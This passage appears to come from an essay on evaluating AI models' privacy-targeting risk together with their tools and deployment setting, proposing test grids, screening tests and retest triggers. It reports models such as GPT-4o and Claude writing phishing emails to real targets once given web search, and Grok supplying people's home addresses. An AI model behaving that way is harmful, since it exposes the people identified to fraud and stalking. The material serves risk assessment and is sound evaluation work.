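The best-known argument against assessing the model on its own is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Narayanan, who also co-wrote the Netflix study, and Kapoor argue that most questions about misuse can't be answered without knowing where and how people will use the model. For example, a phishing email may look exactly like an ordinary work email about a deadline, because the harmful part is the page behind the link. A model that writes the email has no access to that page, so it could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

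Requests for someone's address have the same problem, so the essay explains well why refusals alone can't prevent targeting. It is less persuasive as a reason to ignore differences between models, because how much a tool adds depends on the model's ability.

Tools can change which requests a model refuses, as well as what information it can use. Kim and colleagues asked three models to write emails requesting login details or money, with the researchers' own addresses as targets. Without web access, all three refused. With search, GPT-4o and Claude wrote the emails in most of the settings tested, and only Gemini kept refusing. A developer who tested the models only without tools would have concluded that all three products refuse such requests.

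*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which models handled simulated financial transactions under the same prompts and rules, with and without working tools. Having tools greatly changed how safely the models behaved. The study used separate scores for what a model wrote, what it tried to do and what actually happened, because an outside guardrail can block an action while the model keeps attempting it. It covers only one simulated field, so the size of the effect may not carry over to searches for people.

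*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests agents over several turns of conversation, draws a similar boundary. It treats an agent's safety as a property of the model, the software that controls it and the environment in which it works, taken together. Under that definition, GPT-4o with search excerpts and GPT-4o with full pages are different systems to test, which fits the results for student names.

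Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. This is right about where to put safeguards, but an assessor need not measure the risk in the same place. An assessor could find that a model with search names too many people, and the developer could then train the model to refuse, block certain sites or limit accounts. Repeating the test would show which of these worked.

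The essay is also out of date in one respect. In 2024, a typical model wrote the email and had no access to the rest of the plan. An agent that looks up the victim, reads their employer's website and drafts the message handles much more of the plan, so it has more chances to detect that something is wrong. It still can't determine why the user wants the information. Judging by the models Kim and colleagues tested, more context alone does not make a model refuse more often.

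### Testing the whole setting

The same model with the same tools can do very different amounts of harm, depending on who uses it and what the web contains about the person they are looking for. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, make the general case for including such things. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, propose three layers of evaluation:

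- *Capability* covers what the system can produce, such as the name behind a pseudonym.
- *Human interaction* covers what happens when people use it, including how easily someone with bad intentions gets what they want.
- *Systemic impact* covers wider effects. In this field, one might be that people stop posting about illness or politics because they expect someone to identify them.

The idea of testing the whole setting comes from safety engineering. Engineers who worked with hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes could test each part and add up the results. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this fails when people and software interact freely, because parts that each seemed safe can cause harm in combination. They surveyed evaluations up to October 2023 and found that most tested capability.

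Their framework is less clear about tools. They define an AI system as a model, possibly with added filters, that is ready to go into a product. A map database could count as part of the system's capability or as part of the application around it. They say the boundaries between layers are gradual, but an evaluator who followed the framework closely could still leave search out of the first layer and assume someone else would test it in the second.

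Later work has tried to make the setting easier to describe. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing how vulnerable and resilient a country is, alongside tests of the models used there. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) suggests asking of any deployment how much weight the AI's output carries compared with other evidence, and how bad a wrong decision would be, including whether anyone is likely to notice the error in time. A police officer who treats a match from Raven as a lead to check creates much less risk than one who uses the same software but treats a match as grounds for a search.

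The cases support this position. The agent in the Swiss location study, for example, would presumably do worse in a country without a public residential register. Changes to websites could also reduce the risk from every model at once, a benefit that a test of the model alone could not detect. Kim and colleagues suggest that sites listing staff details should block automated visitors or show them scrambled information until a person takes a deliberate step.

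More exposure does not always make tools more effective, however. In the phishing survey by Kim and colleagues, more public information was available about academics than about people in other jobs. The published rates imply that, with search, the number of academics who said they would click rose from 8 to 11 for Claude's emails and from 4 to 7 for GPT-4o's. Among the others, it stayed at 5 for Claude and rose from 2 to 5 for GPT-4o. With groups of 33 and 27 people, chance could easily explain these differences, so they are no reason to think that search helped more against the academics.

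The main weakness of a whole-setting assessment is that nobody has the numbers for it. In its simplest form, the expected number of people found is

*F* = *n* × *r*

where *n* is the number of attempts and *r* is the share that succeed. An experiment can estimate *r* for a particular group of people, but for most products *n* is as hard to find out as it is for Grok. The formula is more useful for comparisons. If a new search tool raises *r* from 16% to 34%, as it did for o3's photographs, it roughly doubles the number of successes for the same number of attempts. The true increase could be larger, because a tool that works better may attract more people who want to misuse it.

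A general-purpose assistant also has no single setting. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes how an organization can write down where and how it will use a system before testing it. In the paper's example, software ranks applicants for a job in rail operations, and the employer can state who will see the ranking and how they will use it. OpenAI could not write such a description for everyone who uses ChatGPT. Weidinger and colleagues suggest choosing a few hypothetical uses, starting with the riskiest. For targeting, these might include a former partner who knows the victim's name and old address, a stranger with one photograph, and an employer trying to identify an anonymous critic.

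Measuring exposure can itself harm people. To find out how easily an agent could locate survivors of domestic abuse, researchers would have to assemble a list of them and search for their addresses. Weidinger and colleagues warn that including a group in an evaluation sometimes amounts to surveilling it. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting volunteers who take similar precautions online, though they might still differ from people in real danger.

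### Three practical objections

With five kinds of tool, such as uploaded files, web search, page reading, maps and people databases, there are 32 combinations for every model, which is too many to test. But a tester could learn most of what matters from twelve: no tools, each kind alone, all five together, and all five minus each one in turn. The single-tool tests show what each kind adds to the model, and the removal tests show what a developer would gain by withdrawing it. *AgentBoundary* (2026) shows that testing on this scale is feasible. It tested ten combinations of models and control software on a benchmark of 2,787 groups of tasks, checking whether an agent completes permitted work and stops before a harmful action.

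Many differences between setups also have little effect. When Ji and colleagues had a second model choose the best of four attempts, replacing a small judge with GPT-5 raised accuracy at 500 m on the easy images from 44.2% to only 45.8%. Giving the untrained model maps instead of web search made a far larger difference. It therefore makes sense to group tools by the data they reach and test one good example from each group. Someone may later build a much better example, though, as happened when Gemini moved from its ordinary web version to the profiling agent.

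*Search results change from day to day.* A page may disappear, or a search engine may rank it differently, so two testers could get different results from the same model. These differences hardly matter for a large effect, since no ordinary change in ranking would turn 0.7% into 99%. They matter more for GPT-5's gain of 13 points on fewer than a hundred video frames. Testers can run the same cases on several days and report the spread. They can also save the pages and test later models on the saved copy, which makes comparisons fair but less realistic as the copy ages. Someone could also use saved pages about real people to find them, so the copy should cover only people who have agreed.

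Testing the model alone would avoid the changing results, but it would also leave out the pages that list people's addresses. The resulting estimate of the risk would be stable but far too low.

*Responsibility becomes unclear when safety depends on more than the model.* In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the question of responsibility is "extremely messy". If safety were a property of the model, a company would be liable only when its model broke a safety guarantee. Weidinger and colleagues divide responsibility for testing by layer. Model developers have the main duty to test capability, application developers are best placed to test human interaction, and governments and other outside groups are often best placed to test systemic impact.

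That division works better for some products than for others. xAI built both Grok and the model behind it, so the first two duties fall on the same company. The duties are harder to assign for Raven, because Graylark sells the tool, property sites publish the pictures and a police officer decides what to do with the match. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal idea that may help. The least cost avoider principle assigns the duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Other assistants declined similar requests for home addresses, which suggests that xAI could have prevented Grok's answers at little cost. For Raven, property sites might be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost by deleting pictures of rooms once a home has sold.

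Testing each toolset separately can inform such decisions by showing which party could have prevented the harm, but not how to divide the blame. If removing either the model or the browser would have stopped a search, either supplier could have prevented it.

### What a report could state

A useful report would include a grid for each model that lists the toolset separately from the data it can reach, because the same search tool is less dangerous if it can't open people-search sites. Existing results would fill some of the rows.

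| Toolset | Data it reaches | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | What the model remembers | Claude Fable 5.2 named 55% of peer reviewers |
| Code and uploaded files | Records the user already has | GPT-5 matched 79.2% of Netflix users from two ratings |
| Web search | Short excerpts from public pages | GPT-4o found 27.4% of students, among many wrong names |
| Search and page reading | Full public pages | GPT-4o found 99.0% of students |
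| Maps | Places and their positions | Qwen3-VL-30B placed 16.2% of photographs within 500 m |
| People or property databases | Compiled addresses or pictures of homes | Grok gave 10 current addresses for 33 names, but nobody has independently tested Raven's house-matching |
| Connected accounts and memory | Private posts, messages and contacts | A complaint about Meta AI |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so they don't form a scale. In a real report, one model would attempt the same tasks in every row. Each entry should give precision, recall, abstentions, refusals and cost. It should also count the wrong names the model stated with high confidence and the names that appear in the search log but not in the answer. Describing the people tested is just as important, because a result for published researchers is weak evidence about people with no public profile.

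The report should then name the strongest plausible setup and state whose resources it assumes. A fraudster with a few cents per target and a stalker with $50 and a free weekend need separate tests. The stalker test should allow several attempts per target and use the best control software the testers can build. Even that would give only a minimum estimate of what an attacker could do. Ji and colleagues note that their agent still used maps far less well than people do, and never worked out which way a camera faced from the positions of nearby places.

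Developers may not be the right people to build this setup. *AI safety is not a model property* points out that a company gains little from creating the most powerful attack it can, because it may then have to admit that it is releasing a model that makes the attack possible, so the essay recommends outside testers. These testers would have to keep some details private, as Lermen and colleagues did when they withheld their agent, exact prompts and tool settings to prevent misuse. They could publish the grid and the results, and give the full method to a regulator or a government institute.

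A developer could present the results as a safety case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) mentions a cybersecurity template that breaks such a claim into scenarios with specific attackers, kinds of harm and targets. A claim about targeting might be that a stranger with $5 and one anonymous post can identify fewer than 2% of people who have no public profile. To support this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 150 suitable volunteers and no correct identifications, since the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n* when all *n* attempts fail.

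The results would also need an expiry condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that a deployed system may gain tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, leaving the earlier findings incomplete. The EU's Code of Practice already requires updates for some changes of this kind, but only for systemic risks. For personal targeting, the cases suggest these triggers for a new test:

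- The product gains a tool that reaches a new kind of data. A zoom function would probably not qualify, but a map or property database would.
- A new model replaces the old one. Claude Fable 5.2 was much better at finding Reddit usernames without tools than Claude Opus 5.5, which was less than two months older.
- The assistant gains access to accounts, contacts or stored profiles of people who do not use it.
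- The developer relaxes a refusal rule or removes an instruction. Judging by Wen and Li's test of an instruction not to identify anyone, removing one could more than triple the number of people identified.
- The price per attempt falls sharply, which could put a method that once suited only stalkers within reach of mass fraud.
- A credible report shows that someone used the product to find a victim.

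Running the full grid after every small update would be excessive, so developers could start with a screening test on a fixed group of volunteers. With 100 volunteers and a recall of about 20%, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a jump as large as the one from adding maps, but developers could miss a series of small increases unless they compared each result with the last full test as well as the previous screening.
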